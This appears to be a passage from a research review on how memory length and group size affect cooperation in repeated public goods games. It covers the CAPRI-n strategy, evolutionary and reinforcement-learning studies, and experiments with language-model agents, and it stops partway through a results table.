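For three players, Murase and Baek checked all 1.1 trillion deterministic memory-2 strategies, which choose each action based on the last two rounds, without randomness. About 3.5 million were defensible, but none was efficient. The best kept the group in full cooperation only about an eighth of the time. By extending the memory to three rounds and changing some of the moves, the researchers turned 256 of these partly efficient strategies into ones that met every requirement.

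They then proved that a strategy for n players cannot be both efficient and defensible unless its memory length m is at least n. A defensible player has to keep defecting as long as any co-player does. A group stuck in full defection can therefore escape only if n − 1 players contribute by mistake at the same time. For cooperation to prevail as mistakes become rare, it has to break down less often than full defection does, so it must survive any combination of n − 1 mistakes.

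One player might make all of those mistakes in consecutive rounds. A memory of n − 1 rounds would then cover the mistakes but not the cooperation before them, so nobody could tell who had started defecting. Malicious co-players could exploit this by defecting first, waiting until Alice defected in self-defence, and then making the same moves as innocent players recovering from a mistake by Alice. She would return to cooperation without realising that they owed her anything, and they could exploit her again.

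All-or-none can work with a shorter memory because it isn't defensible, meaning that other players can come out ahead of it. The bound m ≥ n on memory length therefore applies to strategies that forgive mistakes and never let anyone come out ahead, but not to every form of cooperation in groups.

### A strategy for any number of players

The memory-3 strategies covered only three players. The forgiving strategy that Murase and Baek later constructed works for any number and uses a memory of 2n − 1 rounds. They named it CAPRI-n after its five rules:

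- **Cooperate:** contribute if everyone contributed in the last round.
- **Accept:** if the last round of full cooperation is further back but still in memory, and nobody has defected more often than you since then, contribute.
- **Punish:** if someone has defected more often than you since then, defect.
- **Recover:** if memory contains no round of full cooperation, but all players except one contributed in the last round, contribute.
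- **In all other cases:** defect.

A player defects if any two players' defection counts in memory differ by n or more. Otherwise, it follows the rules for cooperating, accepting and punishing.

The table shows three CAPRI-3 players with ρ = 1.5 as they correct a mistake by Alice:

| Round | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Alice's payoff | Bob's and Charlie's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | contributes | contributes | contributes | 1.5 | 1.5 each |
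| 1 | defects by mistake | contributes | contributes | 2.0 | 1.0 each |
| 2 | contributes (accept) | defects (punish) | defects (punish) | 0.5 | 1.5 each |
| 3 | contributes (accept) | contributes (accept) | contributes (accept) | 1.5 | 1.5 each |

After round 2, each player has defected once since the last full cooperation, so nobody has anything left to punish. Bob doesn't mistake Charlie's defection for an attack because he compares everyone's totals, and Charlie has defected no more often than Bob has. Each player earns 2.5 over rounds 1 and 2, compared with 3 if Alice had not slipped.

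CAPRI-n can also punish an individual in a game where nobody can exclude anyone. Alice contributes while the others withhold, so in round 2 she gets 0.5 and they get 1.5. The punishment works only if she cooperates. If she refuses, Bob and Charlie keep defecting and she loses the benefits of cooperation.

Mistakes take longest to correct when a player slips again just as cooperation is about to return. If Alice defects by accident in rounds 1 and 3, the others punish her in rounds 2 and 4, and full cooperation resumes in round 5. To decide what to do in round 5, the players need to remember rounds 1 to 4 and round 0, when everyone last cooperated. In general, n − 1 mistakes of this kind take up 2(n − 1) rounds, and the players must also remember the round of full cooperation before them, so they need to remember 2n − 1 rounds in total.

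The strategy is defensible because co-players can exploit it only briefly. If someone breaks full cooperation, a CAPRI-n player loses out once and then punishes. It normally contributes again only after the offender has made up the difference, or after it was the only defector in the last round and so gained an advantage over the others.

CAPRI-n is efficient because full cooperation is less likely to end than full defection. When all n players use it, the probability of leaving full cooperation is at most of the order of eⁿ per round, where e is the error rate, while the probability of leaving full defection is about neⁿ⁻¹. As e approaches zero, the group spends nearly all its time cooperating. Murase and Baek simulated groups with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and found full cooperation 99.9% of the time with two players, 99.7% with three and 97.8% with four.

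But recovery can take an extremely long time. At an error rate of 1%, three players stuck in full defection would escape after about 3,300 rounds on average, while ten players would need about 10¹⁷. In practice, a large group that starts out defecting will keep defecting, even if every member has adopted CAPRI-n. The researchers also warn that, at realistic error rates, breakdowns could outnumber recoveries once a group exceeds a certain size.

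With ten players, CAPRI-n requires a memory of 19 rounds. The LSTM agents on the pasture received 25 observations, which would have been enough. But CAPRI-n also requires players to count each co-player's defections separately, which agents cannot do if they see only anonymous totals.

### How the number of possible histories grows

Each of n players either contributes or defects in each of the m remembered rounds, so there are 2ⁿᵐ possible histories. A deterministic strategy specifies an action for each history, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿᵐ possible strategies. That is about 10¹⁹ for two players who remember three rounds and about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ for three players who remember five.

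Stewart and Plotkin avoid this explosion by having players remember only totals: how often they contributed over the last m rounds, and how often all their co-players combined did. The number of cases is then only ((n − 1)m + 1)(m + 1). With the memory length that CAPRI-n uses, the two counts compare as follows:

| Players | Rounds remembered | Full histories | Histories as totals |
|---|---|---|---|
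| 2 | 3 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 32,768 | 66 |
| 4 | 7 | about 270 million | 176 |
| 10 | 19 | about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ | 3,440 |

Totals are enough to work out the group's combined earnings, but they don't show who defected or when. A player who remembered only totals could not follow CAPRI-n, because it could not tell ten defections by one co-player from one defection by each of ten.

A recurrent network doesn't need a separate entry for each history, since it can learn to respond the same way to similar ones. A good summary can be short, as in CAPRI-n, whose rules rely mainly on the last round, the time since full cooperation and each player's number of defections. But Murase and Baek knew what they wanted the summary to achieve, whereas a learning agent has to discover from its rewards which details matter. In their 2018 paper, Murase and Baek thought that evolution could in principle find such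 strategies but might take exceedingly long.

Researchers have tested whether CAPRI-n can spread and persist in simulated populations playing a three-player game. It spread widely when they added it to the 64 deterministic memory-1 strategies. They then tested 5 million random strategies with the same memory length as CAPRI-n, and none was more likely than chance to displace it. They could not prove that no strategy could do so in games with three or more players.

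### Group size and memory in evolving populations

CAPRI-n is one carefully designed strategy among an enormous number. Stewart and Plotkin ask how common durable cooperative strategies are. They imagine a population of N individuals who repeatedly play public goods games in groups of n and tend to copy those with higher payoffs. A strategy counts as cooperative if a population that uses it settles into full cooperation. The "volume of robust strategies" is the probability that a randomly drawn cooperative strategy can resist invasion by every non-cooperative strategy. They define a corresponding volume for strategies that settle into full defection. Comparing the two indicates roughly how much time an evolving population will spend cooperating.

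As groups grow, the volume of robust cooperative strategies shrinks and that of robust defecting strategies grows. This happens partly because contributors get back a smaller share of their own contributions, and partly because one player's punishment has less influence on whether a defector prospers. Some robust cooperative strategies still exist for any group size, as long as the population is much larger than the group. If the whole population plays in a single group, only strategies resembling tit-for-tat remain, and these are unstable when players make mistakes.

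In pairs, longer memory makes cooperative strategies harder to invade because it allows players to punish someone who defects only occasionally. Defecting strategies gain much less from it, because players who use them already defect most of the time and have little cooperation left to withhold. Stewart and Plotkin confirmed this pattern by drawing a million random strategies and testing them against 100,000 random invaders.

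They then let memory evolve along with behaviour in populations of ten. Individuals started with one round of memory, and the benefit was only 1.2 times the cost of contributing. When the individuals played in pairs, memory lengthened, cooperators replaced defectors and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common than cooperation.

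This result resembles the gap between one agent and ten on the pasture, but it is weaker evidence about learning agents than it may seem. Because all ten individuals were in the same group and copied whoever earned more, a strategy could spread by hurting the others more than it hurt its user. A reinforcement learner responds to its own reward, so making others earn less does not in itself reinforce a strategy. The researchers also directly measured how longer memory affects these volumes only for pairs, and how group size affects them only for memory-1 strategies. The prediction that memory helps less in larger groups comes from their equations and from simulations of populations of ten, which compared groups of two with a group of ten but tested no sizes in between.

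### What longer memory adds between two players

Even in two-player games, population size and mutation rate can matter more than memory length. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated populations that evolved by copying and mutation. With 1,000 individuals and a mutation rate of 1%, memory-1 strategies reached the highest possible payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tested. With 100 individuals and rare mutations, payoffs stayed low in many of the same games.

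Nowak attributes the difference to diversity. Cooperation usually ends because reciprocators gradually become too lenient, and frequent mutation in a large population slows this drift by maintaining a mix of strategies. Remembering a second round made a clear difference in some Snowdrift games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other and the highest joint payoff comes from taking turns. Stewart and Plotkin found that memory helped, but their populations of ten were far smaller and had rare mutations, so the benefit may partly reflect conditions that make cooperation difficult for players with short memories. Nowak studied only pairs, so it is unclear whether larger and more diverse populations would help groups as much.

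Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, also found that longer memory helped only in some populations. When everyone in a population played with everyone else, remembering three rounds led to about as much cooperation as remembering one, and sometimes less. When the population consisted of 1,000 separate pairs whose members occasionally copied outsiders, remembering three rounds led to nearly full cooperation, even where cooperating brought little benefit.

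In that setting, a strategy had to do at least as well as its partner and also earn enough for outsiders to copy it. Only strategies that were both efficient and defensible did well on both counts. They made up about 4 in 10 million of the strategies that used all three rounds of both players' moves, yet selection favoured them strongly enough that they took over. However, the simulations did not start from individual agents improving their own rewards, and the game still had only two players.

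The kind of memory also matters. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) studies strategies that respond only to the partner's moves. For any memory length m, some of these strategies sustain cooperation by becoming less generous with each defection they remember. If cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, a player who only counts defections must lower its probability of cooperating by at least c/(mb) for each one to sustain cooperation. With b twice c and a memory of three rounds, that is at least one sixth per defection.

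In evolutionary simulations with up to three rounds of memory, longer memory increased cooperation when players could respond to the order of their partner's moves, but had almost no effect when they only counted those moves. This appears to conflict with Stewart and Plotkin's finding that longer memory favours cooperation even when players remember only totals. The results may differ because Stewart and Plotkin's players also counted their own contributions, which lets a player consider whether a partner's defection might be a response to its own. If the order of moves matters in groups too, agents that compress a long history into totals could lose much of the benefit of remembering it.

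## Whether independent learners with memory find cooperation

Cooperative strategies for groups exist, but an independent learner has to find one by trial and error. It acts roughly at random at first, then gradually favors the actions that have brought it more reward. Whether this leads to cooperation depends on the other agents, which are learning at the same time, and on how much reward an agent gets from its own restraint.

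### Learning while others learn

In the apple-gathering game of Perolat and colleagues, an early test of deep networks on a shared resource, the agents' surroundings changed greatly as they learned. For roughly the first 900 episodes, agents gained nothing from firing the beam that removes a competitor, and they learned not to use it. They also became better at finding apples, and at the worst point they stripped the map bare about halfway through each episode. Once apples were scarce, removing a competitor benefited them. From about episode 1,500 the agents started using the beam again, and later they used it even when apples were fairly plentiful.

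The rules of the game stayed the same, but the beam became valuable because the other agents had learned to harvest faster. What each agent had learned about the beam early in training was therefore wrong later. In a version without the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour, which suggests that more practice alone does not explain the restraint of the agents that had it.

Recurrent memory doesn't remove this problem. An agent can remember what the others did over the last 25 steps, but it learned how to respond by training against earlier versions of them. Early in training, the record may also be useless. Barbosa (2019), in *Learning Dynamics in Populations of Actor-Critic Agents*, points out that the best reply to players who act at random is to defect, because nothing a player does will change what they do next. A learner surrounded by such players has no reason to reciprocate,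 and the others have no reason to start until it does.

Exploration maintains some of this randomness. Like accidental defections, exploratory moves become more frequent as a group grows, which makes it harder for an agent to detect signs of reciprocity.

### How much reciprocity a learner has to meet

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) work out when reciprocity is common enough to make cooperation advantageous. They use the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up c and the partner gains a larger benefit b. A strategy consists of p, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly the player reciprocates.

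If a player cooperates a little more often, it pays c for each extra act of cooperation. Its partner responds by cooperating more often too, by r times as much, which returns br. Cooperating more therefore pays when

br > c

that is, when the partner's r is greater than c/b. With b twice c, the partner has to be at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection.

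Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners that all played one another in pairs and repeatedly adjusted p and q in whichever direction raised their own payoff fastest. They started with random strategies, so r was zero on average and most learners gained by cooperating less. Forgiveness (q) collapsed first. The outcome then depended on how many learners still had a high p. When all of them learned at the same speed, too few still had a high p, and the population ended in permanent defection.

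When learning speeds varied, the population instead arrived at generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that nearly always cooperates after cooperation and does so about half the time after defection. The slow learners had barely changed their initial strategies, so some were still reciprocating when the others had stopped forgiving. That was enough to make cooperation worthwhile for everyone else. Cooperation could also recover from a disturbance in this population, which Wolfe and Plotkin prove is impossible when everyone learns at the same speed. Both populations played the same game with the same selfish goal and remembered only one round.

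Their learners played in pairs, and the threshold is harder to reach in a larger group. In the earlier ten-player public goods game with ρ = 3, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.7 per round. If one co-player responds by contributing in the next round instead of defecting, the first player gains 0.3. Ignoring any later effects, at least three co-players have to respond before contributing raises the player's total payoff. In a pair with ρ = 1.5, contributing lowers the player's payoff by 0.25 and a single response returns 0.75. One reciprocator is therefore enough to teach its partner to cooperate, but in the larger group several have to appear at once.

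### When learning preserves cooperation

An outcome is stable under learning if agents that drift slightly away from it learn to return to it. Several outcomes can be stable in the same game. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, prove that a strategy is stable in this sense whenever each action it prescribes earns strictly more discounted reward than the alternatives. They then derive the conditions for several games.

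For two players who remember one round of the donation game, one candidate is win-stay, lose-shift. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if their moves differed. When both players use it, a defector gains c in the first round, because it saves the cost of cooperating. In the next round both defect, and the defector loses the b − c that it would have earned from mutual cooperation. After that, both cooperate again. Defecting doesn't pay when γ(b − c) > c, or

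γ > c/(b − c)

If b is five times c, the discount factor only has to exceed 0.25. If b is no more than twice c, the strategy isn't stable at any discount factor, because one round of punishment can't outweigh the gain from defecting.

Grim trigger has a lower threshold, γ > c/b, because its punishment never ends, but it becomes unstable when players are very patient and rarely explore. Tit-for-tat isn't stable here, because a patient learner facing it does best to cooperate unconditionally and an impatient one does best to defect. Two learners that remember one round can therefore sustain stable cooperation, but not with tit-for-tat.

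Permanent defection is stable too, so we can't tell from these conditions where learning will end up. In simulations with b = 5c and γ = 0.999, Geng and colleagues started pairs of Q-learners in permanent defection and found that the pairs moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Each agent updated its estimates from batches of 64 interactions, and Geng and colleagues attribute the escape to random variation between batches.

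A closer study of this effect used a Stag Hunt played once per interaction. Learners escaped defection sooner when batches were smaller, and the rate of escape fell exponentially as batch size grew, so doubling the batch roughly squares an already small rate. Two groups with the same memory and incentives can therefore reach different outcomes because one learns from noisier data.

### Cooperation that comes from too little exploration

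Learners can also appear to cooperate for a reason that has nothing to do with reciprocity. Geng and colleagues analysed two identical Q-learners with no memory in a one-shot donation game, where defecting is always better. If both start with optimistic estimates and explore with a probability below

1 − √(c/b)

they can go on cooperating most of the time. With b twice c, the limit is about 29%.

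This happens because the two learners switch actions together. When their estimates begin to favor defection, both defect, both earn little, and their estimates for defection fall again. They then return to cooperation before either has learned how much it could earn by defecting alone. More exploration prevents this, because each learner then defects against a cooperating partner often enough to learn that defecting alone earns more.

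A high cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence that learners have found a strategy based on history. The evidence is stronger if memoryless learners defect under the same conditions, or if learners with memory still cooperate when they explore more.

### A limit on group size that patience cannot remove

Geng and colleagues also derive a condition for groups of k players whose environment can degrade. Contributions to a public good are multiplied by r_A in the good state and by a smaller factor, r_B, in the degraded state. The chance that the good state degrades equals the share of players who defect. The environment recovers only if everyone contributes. Each player observes the current state but not anyone's past actions.

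Contributing in both states is stable when

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, which ensures that contributing also pays in the degraded state.

The formula follows from what happens when one player defects once. Suppose that contributing costs one token. The defector saves the token but loses its share of the return, so it gains 1 − r_A/k. With probability 1/k, the environment degrades. Everyone keeps contributing, so the damage lasts only one round and costs the defector r_A − r_B. With r_A = 3 and r_B = 1.5, the two sides compare as follows:

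| Players (k) | Immediate gain from defecting | Expected loss in the next round, before discounting | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.375 | above 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | none is high enough |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.15 | none is high enough |

Groups of four can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough, but no amount of patience is enough for groups of five. Larger groups make cooperation harder here because each contributor gets back less of its own token and each defector is less likely to cause the damage that would deter it. Even as γ approaches 1, cooperation requires a group smaller than 2r_A − r_B. Since r_B is greater than 1, ten players would need a multiplier above 5.5 in the good state.

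The researchers checked the condition in a population of 105 Q-learners with multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and a discount factor of 0.999. The formula gives a limit of about 4.4 players. Cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

Memory can achieve more than this, since grim trigger can sustain cooperation in a group of any size if nobody makes mistakes. Geng and colleagues' agents can't threaten to withdraw cooperation in that way. They see whether the environment has degraded, a one-bit trace of past behaviour, and in the stable strategy they contribute either way. The result shows how weak the incentive to cooperate becomes when only the environment responds to a defector. Geng and colleagues leave longer memories to future work.

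### Five learners that remember one round

Much research on learning in public goods games cannot test reciprocity either. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, note that agents in most of these studies observe only their own past actions. The best evidence that independent learners can find cooperation in a group comes from the studies that give agents a record of others' actions.

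Barbosa, Reali Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Cooperation in N-Person Dilemmas through Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of five agents in a public goods game where the multiplier was 2 and contributing cost one token. They compared agents that received different information about the previous round. One type received none. Another was given its own action and what most of the others had done. The best informed type was given its own action and the exact number of contributors.

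After the agents had learned for 20,000 rounds, the researchers fixed their strategies. They then built each test group with one agent from each of five separately trained groups, so no agent could rely on habits specific to its original group. Over 1,000 such tests, the best-informed agents contributed about 80% of the time, while the baseline agents, which knew only the majority action, contributed 35% of the time.

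The baseline agents learned by a method similar to Q-learning, with a fixed 0.1% exploration rate, while the best-informed agents used an actor-critic method, which learns the probability of contributing in each situation separately from its estimates of reward. More information helped only with a suitable learning method. When both types used the baseline method, the better-informed agents generally did worse.

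What the successful agents learned looks quite different from reciprocity between two players:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that a player who contributed does so again | Chance that a player who defected now contributes |
|---|---|---|
| All five contributed | 60% | – |
| Four contributed | 99.95% | 2% |
| Three contributed | 61% | 2% |
| Two contributed | 24% | 2% |
| One contributed | 18% | 6% |
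| Nobody contributed | – | 58% |

The group settles with four contributors and one free rider, rather than with everyone cooperating in four rounds out of five, so a cooperation rate of 80% is close to the highest this arrangement allows. Each contributor earns 0.6 per round and the free rider earns 1.6, while full cooperation would give everyone 1. This is one of the unequal outcomes that the folk theorem permits. A contributor who stops earns an extra 0.6 at once, but the others soon stop as well.

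At the average probabilities in the table, the arrangement lasts about 54 rounds, and a group that has fallen into full defection returns to four contributors after about ten rounds. These learners escape full defection far sooner than CAPRI-3 players would, because they tolerate a free rider. They therefore found a form of cooperation that survives mistakes, even though they remember only one round and see only anonymous totals.

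The main reason for caution is how little the agents explored. Those that knew only the majority action contributed less than 10% of the time when they explored in 1% of rounds, and almost 80% of the time at the lowest exploration rates. According to Barbosa, they contributed more than 60% of the time only when the rate fell to 1 in 100,000. At that rate, agents average 0.2 exploratory moves in 20,000 rounds, so most never explored at all. Much of their cooperation could be due to the lack of exploration that Geng and colleagues describe.

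The same objection is less serious for the best-informed agents. They changed their preferred strategy about 25 times on average during training, while the baseline agents changed theirs fewer than four times, and separately trained agents converged on similar probabilities. Agents that knew nothing about the previous round learned to defect, as one would expect if the successful ones were using history. But Barbosa tested the agents that knew the majority action in groups of three, five, seven and ten, and found the same decline in cooperation as groups grew.

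### Three rounds of history instead of two

Tcaci and Huyck test the effect of memory length more directly in *Navigating the N-Person Prisoners' Dilemma*. Two Q-learners played a three-player prisoner's dilemma with a fixed tit-for-tat player, whose probability of cooperating equalled the share of the other players that had cooperated in the previous round. With two rounds of history, the learners' cooperation fell towards 20%. With three rounds and a high discount factor, it reached about 72% by the end of a 5,000-round run.

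This result is consistent with memory helping cooperation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of remembering a third round. The researchers say the high discount factor also helped make cooperation possible. The larger memory also changes how fast an agent learns. Three players can produce 64 histories over two rounds and 512 over three. In 5,000 rounds, each of the 512 histories would occur only about ten times if all were equally common, so the learners had much less experience of each one. They may have cooperated partly because they had not yet learned to defect, like some of the foragers with an LSTM.

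A fairer comparison would keep the discount factor the same and run each version until the strategies stopped changing. It would also replace the tit-for-tat player with a third learner, because a player that always reciprocates provides the incentive to cooperate that learners have trouble creating for themselves.

Tcaci and Huyck also varied group size, with one Q-learner among tit-for-tat players. In one version, each player chose a single action that affected the whole group. In the other, it chose a separate action towards each co-player. The learner's cooperation over the last 50 of 5,000 rounds was:

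| Players | One action towards the whole group | Separate action towards each co-player |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 93% |
| 7 | 48% | 94% |
| 25 | 12% | 92% |

Diluted influence can explain the decline in the middle column, but a moving target cannot, because only one player was learning. If the learner cooperates in the group of 25, the probability that each of the other 24 players cooperates in the next round rises by 1/24. On average that adds one cooperator, which gives the learner only about 0.13 points, while it gives up between 1 and 2 points by cooperating. The learner benefits further as the tit-for-tat players copy one another in later rounds, but it has to connect those benefits with an action it took many rounds earlier.

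When players can treat each co-player separately, each player in a group of 25 is in effect playing 24 two-player games, and cooperation stays above 90%. These are example runs, so the exact percentages may not be reliable, but the difference is large. It suggests that a learner in a big group is held back less by the number of other players than by being unable to reward or punish them individually.

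Knowing about more neighbours doesn't necessarily increase cooperation. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed 2,500 Q-learners on a grid. Each saw how many of its neighbours had cooperated in the last round, then chose one action to play against all of them. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours and declined with more. With twelve, agents didn't settle on either cooperation or defection. They typically cooperated for a single round before defecting again, and they changed their action in 14% of rounds although they explored in only 1%.

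Ku and colleagues attribute the decline to too much information. But in their experiment, an agent with more neighbours also plays against more partners, each of which responds less to any one agent. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping twelve partners and showing each agent the behaviour of only three, or by keeping three partners and adding information about nine agents it doesn't play against.

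### Recurrent agents that fail without a dilemma

Agents in these games choose between two actions, and the designer decides which facts about the past they receive. An agent in a gridworld, a simulated map of cells, must work out from raw observations which events matter. A recurrent agent can therefore fail to cooperate even when it has no selfish reason to defect.

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) introduces a task in which two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both agents get a larger one if both doors are opened. To earn the larger reward, the agent that finds the key first has to use it and then drop it for the other. An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, so the task isn't a social dilemma. But each agent sees only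 the nine cells around it and usually can't tell whether the other has left the key for it.

All the agents had gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. The researchers trained them with a range of methods, including several designed for cooperation between agents. After training with any of these methods, the agents jointly succeeded less often than they would have by acting randomly. Some agents learned to open their own doors and then kept the key. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help.

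The researchers then gave each agent its own previous action as an extra input, so that its memory could record that it had dropped the key before the joint reward arrived. With this input, agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when higher reward follows them, succeeded much more often than chance, although results varied widely between runs. Agents trained with the other methods still failed.

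The finding matters for the pasture because Payne and colleagues' foragers received totals for the group but not their own previous choices. A single forager could read its last choice directly from the totals, but a member of a group of ten could not. With an LSTM that covered 25 steps, the single agent therefore had a record of its own choices, while the group member's record mixed its choices with those of nine others. This difference could have widened the gap between one agent and ten even if incentives had played no part. Adding each agent's last action to its inputs would be an easy test.

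In *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025) studied a task in which agents might return help only much later. Four agents gathered berries on a map of 30 by 30 cells, divided into quadrants with different resources. At the end of each episode, an agent received a reward that rose steeply with the number of kinds of berry it held, minus a small penalty for each step. Agents could leave surplus berries at trees in the centre for others to collect. The idea comes from Manitokan, effigies where Plains Indigenous peoples left goods for travellers.

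Over 7,000 episodes, the agents learned not to share their berries, although everyone could have earned more by sharing. The time they held on to berries increased until it levelled off after about 3,000 episodes, while the rate at which they dropped berries fell almost to zero. They mostly stayed in their own quadrants.

Nguyen and colleagues do not report that their agents had recurrent memory, so this result does not clearly show that memory failed. They also trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation, a method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Agents trained with versions of that method failed in the key task even when they had memory and knew their own last action. The berry gatherers may have failed because the reward came so late, because they explored too little, or because the training method was unsuitable, rather than because they learned that selfishness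 brought more reward.

The apple-gathering game does not test memory either, because its agents had no recurrent state. Researchers could run the shared-reward test suggested for the pasture in this game, using agents with and without a recurrent layer and disabling the beam so that agents could not exclude one another.

### Restraint among relatives

The most encouraging result for recurrent agents in a large population comes from the simulation by Hamon and colleagues, where agents with LSTMs of only four units evolved restraint. But offspring appeared on the same cell as their parents, so food that an agent left uneaten may often have gone to its relatives. That would favor restraint even if agents could not remember what others did.

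Biologists explain such cases with Hamilton's rule: a costly act can spread if the benefit to others, multiplied by how closely they are related to the actor, is greater than the cost. In the earlier fishery example, a crew that takes one extra fish costs the ten crews three fish later, but bears only 0.3 of that loss itself. Now suppose that the crews are relatives and that R is their average relatedness, from 0 for strangers to 1 for identical copies. The loss that counts is

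0.3 + 2.7R

which exceeds one fish when R is greater than about 0.26. In Hamon and colleagues' simulation, parent and offspring were nearly identical. If an agent's neighbours were mostly its descendants, the group around a patch of food had almost the same interests as a single owner.

Relatives that live close together also compete for the same food, which can weaken this effect, so having near-identical neighbours does not guarantee restraint. But families that stripped their patch would tend to die out or move away, while those that let it regrow could stay and pass it on. Selection could therefore favour restraint even if no individual ever learned that it was beneficial.

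In a follow-up, *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), agents could feed others, and under some conditions they evolved to do so. As feeding became more common, they also directed it more selectively at their own offspring. Kin selection can therefore evolve in this kind of world without anyone programming a preference for relatives. This makes kinship a plausible cause of the earlier restraint but does not prove it, because feeding a child is a different act from leaving food uneaten.

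Memory may still have helped Hamon and colleagues' agents to regulate their eating. The agents observed the cells around them, their own previous action and whether they had eaten, but not how much energy they had left. One item of food replaced the energy that an agent used in 40 steps. To eat only when it needed to, an agent would therefore have to keep track of the time since its last meal, which an LSTM could do. This could support moderate eating without reciprocity, because the agent would be remembering its own state and not its neighbours' conduct.

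Hamon and colleagues' tests do not separate these explanations. Agents that ate less when food was plentiful could have been responding to the food in view, and the newcomers in the test with competitors were the agents' own offspring. A better test would place each offspring at a random point on the map, which would break up families and leave the networks unchanged. If restraint then disappeared, kinship had probably caused it. If restraint survived, researchers could repeat the simulation while clearing the LSTM's state at every step, to test whether restraint depends on memory.

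## Longer histories in language-model agents

Unlike independent learners, agents built on language models do not have to discover reciprocity by trial and error, because their training text already discusses tit-for-tat, overfishing and the tragedy of the commons. If they fail to cooperate, it is unlikely to be because they never encountered a cooperative strategy.

Unlike an LSTM, a language model usually keeps nothing between rounds, so the experimenter puts a record of past rounds into each new prompt, and the model processes the whole record again. Its weights usually stay the same during play. It can still adapt by responding to the history in its prompt, which is called in-context learning, but it cannot learn from its rewards to treat old defections as less important, as an LSTM in training could. Experiments with these agents therefore show what a longer memory can do in general,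 but are only indirect evidence about recurrent networks.

### Up to 80 rounds of history

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models in four repeated games. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds and saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers ran each combination three times.

The prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma each had two players. In the trust game, each player received 10 points for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection. In the traveller's dilemma, each player claimed between 2 and 5 points. Both received the lower claim, but whoever had claimed less also took 2 points from the other. Cooperating meant claiming 5. The fourth game was a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5.

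Each agent was prompted to maximise its long-run total payoff and told that every round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. Agents wrote brief reasoning before choosing.

In theory, these are good conditions for cooperation. With three players and this multiplier, grim trigger deters defection at any discount factor of at least 0.5. The record also listed what each player had done, so an agent that saw five rounds had all the information that CAPRI-3 requires. This is how often the agents contributed in the public goods game:

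| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11.2% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.2% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.6% | 74.9% | 60.1% | 50.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 3.8% | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.2% | 43.5% | 20.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |

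Without any history, most models nearly always defected. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate rose to 75.4% with two rounds of history, then fell to 50.4% with five and 4.0% with 80. Its average payoff dropped from 1.38 points per round to 1.02, barely more than the 1 point from full defection. Llama-3.3-70B contributed in almost every round when it had any history.

Across all four games, Liu and colleagues found that cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. They call the other ten immune because cooperation stayed at 95% or more. However, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dipped to 90% in the trust game, and Llama-4-Scout-17B almost never cooperated in the traveller's dilemma when it saw only one round.

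The size and even the direction of the effect depend on which history lengths are compared. In all 18 combinations, agents cooperated less with 80 rounds of history than with two. But in the public goods game, six of the seven models contributed more with 80 rounds than with none, though the two GPT-OSS models gained only a few points. So some memory helped these groups, but lengthening it did harm.

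The decline occurred in pairs as well as groups, affecting six models in the two-player trust game and five in the three-player public goods game. The researchers did not vary the number of players within a game, so their results cannot show whether long records do more damage as groups grow.

### How old defections can keep a group from cooperating

A longer record is more likely to contain a defection. Suppose each of three players defects by accident in 1% of rounds. A record of two rounds is free of defections about 94% of the time, but a record of 80 rounds only about 9%. An agent that hesitates to cooperate whenever it sees a past defection would hesitate far more often with the longer record.

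Caution can then keep agents from cooperating. One GPT-OSS-20B agent, which saw 20 rounds, wrote that it would keep defecting until both other agents contributed together. If all three agents follow that rule, none will contribute first, and they will be as stuck as CAPRI-3 players in full defection.

However, a record full of defections could be a result of the breakdown and not its cause. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the 80-round record in the trust game but replaced its oldest 78 rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Only the last two rounds were real. The five models they tested cooperated at these rates:

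| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
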